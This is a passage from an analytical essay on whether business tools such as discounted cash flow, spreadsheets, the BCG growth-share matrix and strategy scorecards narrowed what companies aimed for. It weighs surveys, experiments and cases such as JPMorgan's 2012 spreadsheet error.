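The mistake is easy to make because the new product looks like a step down. Ten more years at 15 would be worth 92.2 today, whereas the new product is worth only 22.9 after its cost. But the company can no longer get the 92.2, and doing nothing would leave it with 18.4. An investment can therefore be a company's best choice even if it leaves the company worse off than it is now. In the passage that Isegoria's *Innovation Killers* (2009) reproduces, Christensen and colleagues call the mistake Parmenides' fallacy, a name they take from Philip Bobbitt. It refers to the Greek philosopher who argued that nothing changes.

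### The reply

Christensen and colleagues grant that the mathematics of discounting is "logically impeccable". The formula gives the right answer when analysts use the right baseline, so the error lies with analysts who use the wrong one. Isegoria thought the article might overstate its case but agreed that it had identified a common misuse. *The misapplication of capital investment appraisal techniques* reports a survey suggesting that many British companies applied DCF wrongly. It also notes that earlier claims that such mistakes led to underinvestment were based on a handful of companies or on anecdotes.

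Changing the baseline also gives managers an opportunity to manipulate forecasts. In the example, the new product is worthwhile only if the old one would fall below about 3.7 a year. A manager who wants the money has a reason to forecast 3, and head office may have no way to check. The Mack Institute's *Metrics for Managing Innovation* makes a similar point about revenue and cost estimates generally, and describes NPV as most useful for improvements close to a company's core business, where data are plentiful.

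Discounting also gives companies a reason to reject bad long-term projects. Suppose an executive proposes a new headquarters annex that costs 100 and saves 8 a year for 20 years. The savings total 160, but discounted at 10 percent they are worth only 68 today, so the annex loses 32. Many executives told investors on the conference calls Gormsen and Huber studied that a stable hurdle rate restrains managers who would otherwise enlarge their departments for the sake of it. A company that rejects such projects will look less interested in the long term, but its shareholders will be better off.

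### Was payback any more patient?

It is doubtful that companies looked further ahead before they adopted discounted cash flow, as we would expect if the formula itself had shortened their horizons. Most of them used the payback rule, which ignores everything that happens after a cutoff.

Suppose a factory costs 100 and brings in 15 a year for 20 years. It earns back its cost in just under seven years, so a company that requires payback within five years rejects it, and would even if the factory ran for a century. A company that uses DCF with a 10 percent discount rate calculates an NPV of about 28 and builds it. At 15 percent, the NPV is about −6 and the company rejects it. Using DCF let the company with the 10 percent rate count later income that the payback rule ignores, but the company with the 15 percent rate did no better than the payback user because its rate was too high.

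Few studies compare adopters with other companies, and those that do fail to establish whether discounted cash flow made companies short-sighted. In a later survey, Klammer and colleagues found that the use of sophisticated budgeting methods was related to a company's size, its capital spending and its profits relative to its assets. But large, profitable companies can more easily afford the analysts, and a comparison at one point in time cannot separate the method's effects from existing differences between adopters and other companies. A better study would track the lifetimes of projects that companies approved before and after they switched from payback, and compare them with projects at similar companies that did not switch.

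The case against the formula itself is therefore weak. Foresters used it to justify waiting, and in companies it replaced a rule that left out everything beyond the first few years.

### Hurdle rates that did not come down

The evidence on inflated hurdle rates is much stronger. Gormsen and Huber observed many companies more than once, so they could see how a company's investment changed when its hurdle rate moved relative to its cost of capital. When the gap widened by one percentage point, the company's investment rate over the following year fell by 0.9 points. The estimate held up when they allowed for lasting differences between companies, conditions common to all companies in a given year, stock-market valuations and analysts' forecasts of cash flow.

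This is still not an experiment. Managers who privately expect a bad year might both raise the hurdle and cut spending, and no set of controls can capture everything they know. But the size of the effect matches what a standard model predicts if companies use the rates they announce. Companies with higher hurdles also report higher returns on their projects, as one would expect if they turn down all but the best. Those returns may look like good management even though the companies would have gained from some of the projects they refused.

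Companies are slow to change their hurdle rates. Over periods of less than two years, Gormsen and Huber found no relation on average between changes in a company's cost of capital and changes in its discount rate. A one-point change in the cost of capital was associated with a change in the discount rate of a quarter of a point over three to four years, and about 0.7 points over seven to eleven years. In Graham's survey, 41 percent of American companies had not changed their hurdle rate by a full point even once in ten years. Most companies revise their estimate of the cost of capital every year, so executives knew it was changing. *Sticky Discount Rates* quotes an executive at the packaging company Ball, who told investors in 2015 that its discount rate had been 9 percent "for a long time" although its capital now cost less than 6 percent.

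As interest rates fell after 2002, the average gap at American companies grew from about 3 percentage points to about 5 by 2020. Over the same period, these companies invested less than economists would expect from their stock-market values, and by 2019 the shortfall had reached about 20 percent of the country's capital stock. Gormsen and Huber calculate that the wider gap could account for most of this shortfall. In Duke University's well-known survey of chief financial officers, however, average hurdle rates and average costs of capital were almost the same in 2019 as in 2003, so the gap barely changed. Gormsen and Huber's figures are probably the better guide because they compare each company only with itself, whereas the companies in the survey change from one round to the next.

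Executives can understand the formula and still keep a steady hurdle. Many think investors see one as a sign of prudence, and companies with little competition can keep one more easily. Companies with little market power did not widen their gaps much, presumably because rivals would have taken the business they turned down. But when expected inflation rises, an unchanged hurdle is lower in real terms, and Gormsen and Huber find that companies with stickier rates then invest more.

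High hurdle rates are therefore the part of the charge with the most evidence, but they depart from the textbook method. A company that followed Dean's successors exactly would have cut its hurdle rate as capital became cheaper. Gormsen and Huber's estimates also concern companies' total investment and do not measure how long the rejected projects would have lasted. The claim that long-lived projects suffered most rests on the arithmetic of discounting.

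### What nobody could forecast in money

In *Capital-Budgeting Systems and Capabilities Investments in U.S. Companies*, Baldwin and Clark (1994) blame the decline of many American industries in the 1970s and 1980s on the budgeting and planning systems that companies set up after the Second World War. They reject impatience and expensive capital as explanations, arguing that companies often invested heavily but in the wrong things. The systems worked well for machines and buildings but hid the value of organizational capabilities, such as the ability to experiment, switch quickly between products or get engineers and factory staff to work together, because these were hard to express in a financial forecast.

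An invented example shows how this could happen with correct arithmetic and a reasonable rate. An experimental production line will lose 4 in present value on its own sales. It also gives the company a 30 percent chance of learning enough to launch a second product worth 30 today; otherwise, the company won't launch the product. That chance is worth 9, so the line is worth 5 overall. An analyst who counts only the sales that the marketing department can forecast will report a loss of 4, and the company will reject the line and lose the chance to learn from it.

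The analyst could add the 9 to the calculation, but somebody would have to defend the 30 percent. The chief financial officers in Graham's surveys considered their own forecasts reliable only two years ahead. If a project brings in the same amount every year for 20 years and the discount rate is 10 percent, the first two years make up a fifth of its present value. Even for an ordinary product, the other four-fifths comes from years for which the officers do not trust their own forecasts.

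Practitioners recognized the problem. In Harold Bierman's survey of 102 chief financial officers, which Baldwin and Clark cite, the most common complaint about capital budgeting was that strategic considerations were hard to incorporate. R&D Today reports that IBM nearly ended its work on silicon-germanium, later a highly successful material for computer chips, because of the business model it first used to assess the work, and that the work survived because managers shielded it from the normal review. This is only one case, and people tend to remember the shielded projects that succeeded.

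DCF counts some considerations only by what they earn the company. *The Future as Political Technology* (Andersson, 2024) summarizes Doganova's account of how the drug company Eli Lilly uses DCF to choose which trials to pursue, for example between a new insulin and a risky cancer therapy for a small group of patients. A drug's benefit to patients enters the calculation only as far as it produces sales. Doganova concludes that such companies choose with the investor in mind. But a company that wanted to earn money would have tended to choose the same way without DCF, so the example shows what the tool leaves out more clearly than what it changed.

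Omissions of this kind can sometimes be corrected later. Simpson points out that economists have extended Faustmann's forestry model to cover storms, fires, pests and the carbon that trees absorb. Each addition required somebody to estimate a probability or a price. The probability of a storm can be estimated from past records, but it is much harder to estimate the value of what a company might learn from a factory it has not built.

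Baldwin and Clark's explanation fits the definition of narrowing better than the charge of impatience does, because it describes companies giving less weight to capabilities, which the tool leaves out. Their evidence is a set of case studies, and American manufacturers had other troubles in those decades, including strong Japanese competitors and executives who may have undervalued the factory floor regardless of the budgeting system. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Data on total investment like Gormsen and Huber's could not test it, because a company can spend as much as ever while putting less of the money into capabilities.

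## Spreadsheets: what cheap recalculation did to planning

Unlike discounted cash flow, a spreadsheet doesn't give a company a rule for choosing projects. It is an empty grid that people have filled with budgets, exam grades and nurses' shifts. If spreadsheets changed what companies aimed for, they must have done so in some other way.

### From ledger paper to "what if"

A spreadsheet used to be a sheet of ledger paper, with a row for each expense or source of revenue and a column for each month or year. When one figure changed, somebody had to rework every total that depended on it by hand. The journalist Steven Levy (1984) writes that this annoyed Dan Bricklin, a Harvard Business School student and former programmer, during a 1978 exercise about one company buying another. Bricklin and a friend, Bob Frankston, wrote VisiCalc, a program that recalculated the totals automatically. It went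 on sale for the Apple II computer on October 17, 1979, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*.

In VisiCalc, a cell could hold a formula that referred to other cells. Suppose a shop's yearly plan has sales of 1,000, wages of 600, rent of 150 and staff training of 50, all in thousands of dollars. The profit cell contains the formula "sales minus the three costs" and shows 200. If the owner changes wages to 550, the profit cell immediately changes to 250, and every other cell that depends on wages is recalculated too.

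Mainframe programs could already do such sums, but accountants needed programmers to change the calculations. Winograd explains in *The Spreadsheet* (1996) that forecasting had always involved trying one set of assumptions, looking at the result and trying another. On paper, each attempt took so much work that people made few. VisiCalc let someone with no programming training make dozens in an afternoon, and planning became largely a matter of asking what would happen under different assumptions.

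Lotus 1-2-3 followed in 1983 and soon displaced VisiCalc. It ran on the more powerful IBM PC, and *Computer Chronicles Revisited 86* recounts that it added graphs and a simple database. Users could also record a series of keystrokes as a macro and replay it, which gave them back some of the power of programming. By 1984 Americans were buying more than a million spreadsheet programs a year. As calculation became cheaper, companies wanted more of it. The BBC cites a later count by the podcast Planet Money, which found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 but 600,000 more accountants.

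### What small businesses gained

Large companies had data-processing departments before 1979, so spreadsheets made the most difference to businesses that had none. A computer cost about $3,000 and a program $500 or less. Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses, told Levy that once the figures were on paper, clients would ask questions such as what would happen if the interest rate went from 15 to 18 percent. Before spreadsheets, answering meant redoing the whole sheet, which took Jackson 20 hours. With a spreadsheet, it took him 15 minutes.

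A change in interest rates can decide whether a small business survives. If a shop owner borrows $100,000 to open a second branch that should earn $17,000 a year before interest, the branch makes $2,000 a year at 15 percent and loses $1,000 at 18 percent. A spreadsheet can't predict the rate, but it lets the owner see that the plan depends on it and look for a fixed-rate loan or a cheaper site.

Dick York, a private real estate investor in California, used a spreadsheet while negotiating a lease that combined a monthly rent with a share of profits. He found that beyond a certain point, agreeing to a higher rent would reduce the total paid to the landlord. The landlord, who had no spreadsheet, didn't know this.

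### Levy's interviews

Levy also spoke to Bricklin's partner Frankston, to Lotus's chairman, Mitch Kapor, and its senior product designer, Ezra Gottheil, and to users at an accounting firm, an insurer, an investment bank and a congressional committee. Most described changes in who did the analysis and how often. Theodore Stein, a data-processing executive at Connecticut Mutual Life Insurance, recalled that the chief financial officer once wanted information that the company's experts struggled to produce. The officer took an Apple computer home for a weekend and had the answer by Monday. The following week the experts all came to learn VisiCalc.

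Companies also began to monitor their operations more closely. Executives who used to get quarterly figures could now get them weekly or daily, and some tracked the performance of individual truck drivers. Spreadsheet manuals often used a chart of salespeople's results as an example, and if the company needed to cut costs, executives could find the worst performers with a few keystrokes.

Some users came to enjoy modeling for its own sake. Stein called it "almost an obsession". Allen Sneider, a partner in a Boston accounting firm, built an elaborate model for a client who was thinking of paying $12 million for an artificial turf factory. The client didn't buy the factory and went into business trading spreadsheet templates instead.

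Two of the interviews relate more directly to what organizations aim for. York rebuilt the whole business around Lotus 1-2-3 "to reduce everything in my operation to cash flow", and immediately sold any property that was not bringing in money. Frankston noticed that people who once would have guessed now felt obliged to "run the numbers", and that those without numbers were losing arguments. Frankston said that if one negotiator points to a figure on the screen, the other can hardly reply that something is wrong but they can't say what.

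### What does not fit in a cell

Levy warned that users forget how much of a business the model leaves out, and that it emphasizes the parts that are easy to put into numbers. The shop's plan shows how this could happen without any bias in the software. If the owner sets training to zero, profit rises from 200 to 250 and nothing else changes, because no formula connects training with sales. The cost of training appears on an invoice, but nobody has measured its benefit, which is spread over many sales.

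The owner could add a formula for the benefit. If sales would drop by 6 percent without training, cutting it would reduce the profit to 190. But the owner would have to defend the 6 percent, and not the 50. The grid treats costs and benefits alike, but the people who fill it in usually have better figures for the costs. This makes it easy to ask what would happen if something were cut, and the answer tends to be attractive. Levy imagines an executive who asks what would happen if the company dropped its pension plan and finds a huge gain.

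Levy's best example of the warning, taken from a book by Jim McNitt, is partly a counterexample. Maxwell, a restaurant owner, ran 15 scenarios for a costly renovation. Even the best one returned little more than a money market fund would, so on financial grounds he should have left the restaurant business. Maxwell dropped the renovation but kept the restaurant because he loved the work. Levy argues that a corporate executive who ignored such a result would risk their career. This is plausible, but he names no executive who followed the numbers against their own judgment.

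Levy's essay is good testimony about what early users noticed but weak evidence about causes. Several of the people in it had made money from spreadsheets, and most of the others were enthusiasts. The passage on pensions is hypothetical. York was interested in cash flow before using the software and had "always tried" to get the same information by hand. A later recollection gives Levy's account some support. A reader of Kwak's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) recalled a summer job in the late 1980s at a large New York real estate firm, where the boss remarked that spreadsheets made people think of real estate as a bond. If that happened, it was a real change in how people saw their business, but the evidence is one anonymous comment made over 20 years later.

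### Spreadsheets and the takeover boom

According to Wall Street legend, the financier Michael Milken blamed the hostile takeovers of the 1980s on the inventors of the spreadsheet program VisiCalc. Milken had built the market in junk bonds, which pay high interest because the companies that issue them are more likely to default. The historian William Deringer started two studies from this remark. In *VisiCalc* (2016), he argues that bankers had been able to examine few possibilities because working out the consequences of a merger was so slow, and that once they could model many scenarios together, they could imagine almost any company as a target.

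Spreadsheets were especially useful for leveraged buyouts, in which the buyer borrows most of the price, because debt makes the buyer's return very sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose a buyer pays 100 for a company and sells it a year later. For simplicity, this example ignores the company's earnings during that year.

| Sale price | Return if the buyer pays the full 100 | Return if the buyer pays 20 and borrows 80 at 10 percent |
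|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 percent | −90 percent |
| 105 | 5 percent | −15 percent |
| 120 | 20 percent | 60 percent |

A banker considering such a deal has to know how the result changes with the sale price, the interest rate and many other factors, and working this out on ledger paper could take days.

Screening more companies also tends to inflate the highest estimate. Suppose every available takeover would just break even, and a bank's estimates of the gain are off by random errors with a standard deviation of $10 million. The best-looking of five companies will then have an estimated gain of about $12 million on average, and the best-looking of a hundred about $25 million, all of it error in both cases. A bank that picks the best of many scenarios therefore needs to be more suspicious of the winner than one that compares a few.

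According to a 1990 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, most of the useful restructurings had happened by 1985 or 1986, and most of those deals had been quite profitable. The commentary describes buyout funds then buying mediocre companies at inflated prices, while 25-year-olds made millions "playing computer games with their Lotus spreadsheets". But bankers had spreadsheets during the profitable years too, so the software alone can't explain why the later deals were worse. Buyout funds having too much money and too few good companies to buy would explain it just as well.

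The boom as a whole has strong rival explanations. An article in The New York Review of Books points out that share prices in the early 1980s were historically low compared with the value of companies' assets, so debt-financed acquisitions could be very profitable. Buyers who had trouble raising the money turned to junk bonds, and Time dates Milken's use of them for hostile takeovers to the mid-1980s. When the junk-bond market collapsed around 1990, the wave of buyouts subsided, although spreadsheets kept spreading. *Michael Milken's Spreadsheets* (Deringer, 2020) concludes that Milken's power came from charisma as well as spreadsheets, because people believed he had a vision that went beyond the technical details.

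Spreadsheets probably led bankers to think more takeovers were worth proposing. Bankers and buyout funds already wanted to make money before VisiCalc, so their aim need not have changed. The companies they bought may have had to change theirs, but new owners and heavy debts would have forced that whatever tool the buyers had used.

### Did asking "what if" improve decisions?

In *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, Jeffrey Kottemann, Fred Davis and William Remus tested what-if analysis on a simulated production-scheduling task. About half of the participants did better with it and the rest did worse, yet all but one said it had helped them. Those who did worse still believed it had helped after seeing results that showed otherwise.

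An even split is roughly what chance would produce if the tool made no difference. Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, compared what-if analysis with unaided planning. *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis and colleagues, 1996) reports that they found no significant difference in decision quality. Participants took significantly longer with the tool and rated it as significantly more effective. In related experiments by Davis and Kottemann, people offered a simple but powerful decision rule rated it no more highly than what-if analysis, so users may pass over a better method because they feel they are already doing well.

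Psychologists call this an illusion of control, in which people expect more success when they take an active part, even if the outcome depends partly on chance. Davis and colleagues also considered that seeing many simulated successes might make success easier to imagine and so seem more likely. They proposed an experiment with four groups to separate these explanations. Some participants would type in ten scenarios and others would only read them, and half of the typists and half of the readers would see the predicted results. If typing alone raised confidence, the illusion of control would be the better explanation.

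A later experiment, *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, found that people with higher expectations of success were less inclined to think further before deciding, and more likely to want to refine their existing model than to build another. Anything missing from the first model would then tend to stay missing, however many scenarios they ran. The inflated expectations had no measurable effect on the quality of decisions.

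Some earlier studies of decision software found benefits, some found harm, and many found no difference. A scheduling exercise is also a harder test than some everyday uses. Jackson's clients wanted to know what a higher interest rate would cost them, and a correct spreadsheet calculates that exactly. Because the experimenters gave participants a goal, their results show how well people pursued it and cannot show whether what-if analysis changes people's goals.

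### Errors in working spreadsheets

Users can also be confident in numbers that are wrong. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets and the American financial reporting law of that name, summarizes audits of spreadsheets in real use, which found errors in 94 percent of the spreadsheets and 5.2 percent of formulas. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports a much lower rate across seven audits, 24 percent of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits used methods that were likely to miss errors. The more recent ones found errors in at least 86 percent of spreadsheets.

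Such high figures can arise even when people are careful. If each formula independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 500 formulas has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one error.

Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) measured how much spreadsheet errors affect results in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*. They audited 25 spreadsheets from five organizations and checked every suspected error with the person who had built the spreadsheet. Nine spreadsheets had no errors, and the other 16 had 117 in total. Forty-seven of these errors had no effect on any result, often because the formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell contained the right number. Most of the rest changed a result by less than 10 percent. Four changed one by more than 100 percent, and the largest dollar error was over $100 million.

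How well a spreadsheet was built had little to do with how important it was. One of the best that Powell and colleagues saw scheduled nurses and doctors, and a mistake in it would have done little harm. A financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating billions of dollars in taxes were hard to understand and prone to error. When the researchers asked what kept people from building better spreadsheets, the most common answer was lack of time.

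Undetected errors and changed aims are different harms. A company that acts on a wrong total still has the same aims, and correcting the formula keeps the error out of later decisions. If managers have stopped caring about training because it only ever appears as a cost, there may be no wrong formula to correct. Repeated audits have documented the errors, while the evidence for changed aims is mostly recollection and argument like Levy's. But the auditors could not have found changed aims. An auditor would pass the shop's plan, in which training has no effect on sales. Powell and colleagues say that inspecting a spreadsheet doesn't reveal whether its builder formulated the problem badly, though such mistakes may be the most consequential.

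### JPMorgan's loss in 2012

The best-documented spreadsheet error contributed to a loss of about $6 billion at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invests deposits that the bank has not lent out, lost the money on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank published its own investigation the following January. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the report, acknowledged that regulators and others might see the facts differently.

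To limit its risk, the office used value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period except in rare cases. Early in 2012 it introduced a new model for this estimate. Staff had to copy and paste data between a series of Excel spreadsheets, according to the passages Kwak quotes from the report. The bank's reviewers noticed the problem but approved the model anyway. They asked for the process to be automated, but it never was.

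One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum. If a rate goes from 4 to 5, the correct answer is 1 divided by 4.5, or 22 percent. The spreadsheet gave 1 divided by 9, or 11 percent, and would have halved any other change too. The bank's investigators conclude, in extracts reproduced in *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013), that this probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value at risk. They couldn't tell by how much, when the error first appeared or whether it affected every contract. A separate error left a $400 million loss out of the estimate for April 10. Staff noticed and corrected it promptly, but treated it as a one-off and didn't investigate further.

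The wrong divisor was not the main cause of the loss. *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss* recounts that the bank blamed management failures and a misguided plan to keep up profits while reducing the office's risk-weighted assets, a regulatory measure that determines how much capital a bank needs. An earlier JPMorgan Chase presentation, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), called the office's judgment poor.

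Kwak argues that the direction of the error helps explain why it survived. If the formula had doubled the volatility, the higher risk estimate would have forced the traders to make smaller bets, and someone would have checked the model. Errors that let traders make larger bets don't attract that attention. The person who built the model reported to a trader, who emailed them to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers. The investigators found some evidence that the reviewers then hurried and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. The model also treated some rarely traded contracts as stable because their recorded prices did not change from day to day, which further lowered the measured risk.

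A few errors in one model can't prove a general rule, but they fit Kwak's explanation that the traders' aims influenced the spreadsheet rather than the other way around. People also deliberately adjust models to suit their aims. Levy describes how, when a computer model of the economy projected record deficits, President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, changed its assumptions until the deficits no longer looked like a problem. Kapor told Levy about a venture capital firm that assumed people manipulated their spreadsheets and kept its own model to correct for it.

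## Portfolio matrices and scorecards: experiments on managers' choices

In the historical cases, it is hard to tell whether a company changed because of a tool or adopted the tool because it was already changing. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees the tool. Armstrong and Brodie (1994), in *Effects of Portfolio Planning Methods on Decision Making*, did this with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) matrix, one of the most widely taught planning tools in business. They gave participants a goal, showed some of them the matrix, and counted how many made a choice that went against the goal.

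### Stars, cash cows and dogs

The matrix sorts a company's products by market growth and by relative market share, which is the company's share divided by its largest competitor's. Each of the four cells has a name and a piece of advice.

| | High relative share | Low relative share |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing market | Star: invest | Question mark: analyze further |
| Slow-growing market | Cash cow: take out money to spend elsewhere | Dog: sell or close |

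The advice is to use the money from a company's cows to pay for its stars and its more promising question marks. A company's costs tend to fall as its total output grows, so the market leader should have lower costs than its rivals and bring in more cash. Products in fast-growing markets need cash to keep up with demand.

*Not dead yet* (Madsen, 2017) traces the growth-share matrix to BCG's consulting work in the late 1960s, when conglomerates were buying unrelated businesses and needed a way to divide money among them. BCG's founder, Bruce Henderson, later wrote that a single chart of this kind, projected five years ahead, was "sufficient alone to tell a company's profitability". The consulting firms McKinsey and Arthur D. Little soon offered their own larger grids. Academics attacked the matrix from the late 1970s on, but managers have kept using it. BCG's *The Growth Share Matrix* (2014)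 still recommends balancing investment between unproven businesses and established ones that generate cash.

Few users seem to have asked for evidence. Armstrong and Brodie surveyed business students at four universities, and two-thirds of the 175 who answered thought the matrix would improve decisions in certain circumstances. They could not describe those circumstances, and most cited a textbook or an instructor as their reason for believing this. In Philippe Haspeslagh's earlier survey of large American companies, almost all users of portfolio planning said it had helped them. The people who did worse with what-if analysis on a computer also said it had helped them.

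The matrix leaves out what any particular investment would earn. A dog might have a cheap improvement available, while the only investment available to a star might be a bad advertising campaign.

### A profitable dog and a losing star

Armstrong and Brodie designed their experiment around that possibility. Their 1,015 participants in six countries were undergraduates, MBA students with work experience, and people on courses for middle managers. Each read about a fictional conglomerate that wanted "to maximize profits" and could fund only one of two projects.

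One project was for Digits, a product with a fifth of the leading competitor's share in a market that was not growing, which made it a "dog." An inventor had found a cheaper way to make it. The other project was an advertising campaign for Sunbars, a "star" with one and a half times its main rival's share in a market growing at 20 percent a year.

| Millions of dollars | Digits (dog) | Sunbars (star) |
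|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Return in year 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Return in year 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Return in each of years 3 to 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total return | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Value of the returns today, at 12 percent | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Net present value | +1.3 | −0.8 |

Participants could see without discounting that the Sunbars campaign would lose money, because it would cost 1.8 million and bring in 1.5 million. They also read in the case that they were confident in the forecasts and that neither project would affect the company's other products, its employees or the community.

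The control group received only the case. A second group also received a description of the matrix from a well-known marketing textbook, and a third received a short explanation of net present value with a table of discount factors. People in the second and third groups were asked to imagine that they had just attended a course on their group's method and were wondering whether it might help.

| Group | Participants | Chose the losing star |
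|---|---|---|
| Control | 228 | 44.7 percent |
| Shown the matrix | 296 | 63.5 percent |
| Taught net present value | 232 | 37.1 percent |

Seeing the matrix raised the share of people who chose the losing project by about 19 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect in this case was probably between 10 and 27 points. Because the two groups differed only by chance and in what the researchers gave them, the gap cannot be due to a recession or a new chief executive, as it might be in a real company.

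Armstrong and Brodie were surprised that almost half of the control group, who were not shown the matrix, chose to lose money. Many explained that they were choosing the better product. Armstrong and Brodie suspect that the matrix is popular because it makes this intuition respectable. Most participants probably already knew about the matrix, since only 5 percent of the business students in a separate survey said they knew nothing about it. If so, the experiment compared people who had just been reminded of the matrix with people who had not, and may understate the effect of learning it for the first time.

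Teaching net present value, the right method, helped only a little. The group that learned it did 7.6 points better than the control group, and a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. In some sessions, another group learned a five-year payback rule, and 35 percent of them chose the star, compared with 39 percent of those taught net present value in the same sessions. The payback rule also gave the right answer, because the invention pays for itself in three years and the campaign never does.

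In 1990 Armstrong and Brodie gave 40 middle managers both the matrix and a method based on profit, and 24 of them (60%) chose the star. In the group that received only the matrix, 26 of 42 (62%) chose it, compared with 13 of 36 (36%) in the group that received only the profit method. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a company could not cancel the matrix's effect just by adding a better tool.

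### The 87 percent figure

Armstrong and Brodie also report that 87 percent of the participants who used the matrix in their analysis chose the star, compared with 15 percent of those who calculated profits. Participants chose their own method, so the comparison is not randomized. The researchers could identify the method for 70 percent of participants, based on their notes and the reasons they gave after deciding. Someone who already liked the star could have cited the matrix to justify choosing it.

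Suppose the matrix changes nobody's mind, and 45 out of 100 people choose the star. If 40 of those 45 mention the matrix as their reason, and 6 of the other 55 mention it too, then 40 of the 46 people who appear to have used the matrix, or 87 percent, chose the star.

Comparing the randomized groups gives a better estimate. In the control group, 9 percent of people used the matrix, compared with 58 percent in the group that saw the description, a difference of about 50 points. The share choosing the star differed by 19 points. If the description affected choices only by getting people to use the matrix, it changed the decisions of about 38 percent (19 out of 50) of the people it got to use it. This effect is still large, but much smaller than a comparison of 87 with 15 percent suggests.

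### Was the test fair to the matrix?

Armstrong and Brodie acknowledge that they wrote the case so that the matrix could only mislead. They considered adding a situation in which it might improve decisions, but neither they nor the colleagues they challenged could devise one within their budget. An obvious candidate is the same case with the returns swapped, so that the star makes money and the dog loses it. The matrix would probably have helped there, because it seems to push people toward the star regardless of the figures. The experiment shows that the matrix can outweigh a clear profit figure, but not that it makes decisions worse on average.

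How much harm the BCG matrix does in practice depends on how often its advice conflicts with the more profitable choice. *The Product Portfolio and Man's Best Friend*, a study of industrial-product businesses, found that the four kinds of business do differ in how much cash they generate or consume, as BCG claims. But the average dog in the sample brought in cash, more than the average question mark needed, so a company that closed such a dog would lose a source of money. The study does not show whether investing more in dogs would be profitable, which is what participants in the experiment had to decide.

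The matrix could also help in situations the exercise did not include. Armstrong and Brodie mention a powerful manager who keeps putting money into a dying division. A chart that labels the division a dog might make it easier for colleagues to object. Participants in the exercise also had reliable forecasts, which real companies often lack. Armstrong and Brodie expect people with poorer information to depend on the matrix even more, but they did not test this.

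Some participants may also have misread the figures. The case gives the campaign's returns as "after-tax profits", which could be read as profit after paying for the campaign. On that reading, the star gains 1.5 million in total, but the dog gains 3.5 million. Others may have expected the campaign to keep earning money after the tenth year. Even if it brought in 0.1 million a year forever, it would lose about half a million in present value. Neither misunderstanding would make the star the better choice or explain why people who saw the matrix chose the star more often.

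Referees resisted the paper for three years. In *Management Folklore and Management Science*, Armstrong (1996) counts seven rounds of review with 14 referees at four journals. One referee thought the task might be too demanding for undergraduates, and another thought it too simple. A third called it unfair to the matrix but, Armstrong complains, never proposed a fair test.

When the paper finally appeared, the journal printed it with a critical comment by Robin Wensley, one of the reviewers. *Portfolio Planning Methods* (Brodie, 1994) summarizes his comment in three points: empirical studies of management techniques are worthwhile, managers probably misuse portfolio methods, and the experiment was flawed. The rejoinder says, "We agree with all three points." The one-sided case limits how far the result applies, but people who saw the matrix still chose differently from people who did not,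 and the admitted flaws do not imply that this difference was an accident. Two years later Armstrong ranked the study among his best.

Armstrong also cites two field studies in which companies that used portfolio matrices were less profitable than companies that did not. These studies add little evidence that the matrices reduce profits, because unprofitable companies may have turned to them for help. Armstrong and Brodie acknowledge this problem in the one study they knew of at the time.

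The experiment fits the definition of narrowing, but it is unusual because people gave less weight to the factor that measured their stated goal, profit. The matrix classifies projects by growth and market share and leaves out their return, and people who saw it gave return less weight. They may still have wanted to maximize profit and assumed that growth and share would deliver it. In that case they kept the goal but misjudged how to reach it. The exercise took under half an hour, so it cannot show whether anyone went on favoring stars afterward.

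### When a measure stands in for a strategy

Many companies turn their strategy into a scorecard, a set of measures that managers can follow. A company that wants satisfied customers might track the average score on a customer survey. If managers surrogate, they pursue the score even when doing so conflicts with satisfying customers.

Choi and colleagues tested how pay affects surrogation in two experiments. People surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy and less when it depended on several. They also kept favoring the measure after the incentive was gone, and even when doing so cost them money, so the incentive alone does not explain their choices.

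Surrogation is easy to confuse with ordinary self-interest, as a later experiment shows. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to play the manager of a city's water treatment plant. They chose one of nine cheaper treatments, all of which kept water quality within the acceptable range but could harm people in poor health. Half of the workers received a fixed $5 for the decision, and the other half received a fifth of the savings, converted into dollars at a set rate. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers meant more attention to savings, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay.

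That difference is about one standard deviation, but it doesn't show that anyone mistook savings for good management. Participants with performance pay earned more by saving more, so they may have understood the risk to the water and chosen the money anyway. Akinyele also varied the city council's culture. Some participants read that the council was rigid and cared only about savings within the rules, and others read that it was flexible and listened to warnings. The averages were 6.03 for the rigid council and 5.58 for the flexible one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

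A real case, at the American bank Wells Fargo, has the same ambiguity. The bank measured its cross-selling strategy by the number of accounts per customer, and employees opened roughly 3.5 million unauthorized accounts. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* attributes this to surrogation. But employees had sales targets to meet, and many who opened fake accounts must have known that this did nothing for customers. If anyone surrogated, it was more likely the executives who read the totals as a sign of success.

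Experiments that don't pay participants for the measure are therefore more informative. In the one reported in *Surrogation*, having a measure was enough to make participants treat it as the goal, even when they learned that it counted no more than other measures toward their pay. The paper also supports the explanation that this takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. For example, a manager told to "satisfy the customers" has to work out what that would involve, while "raise the survey score" is already a definite task.

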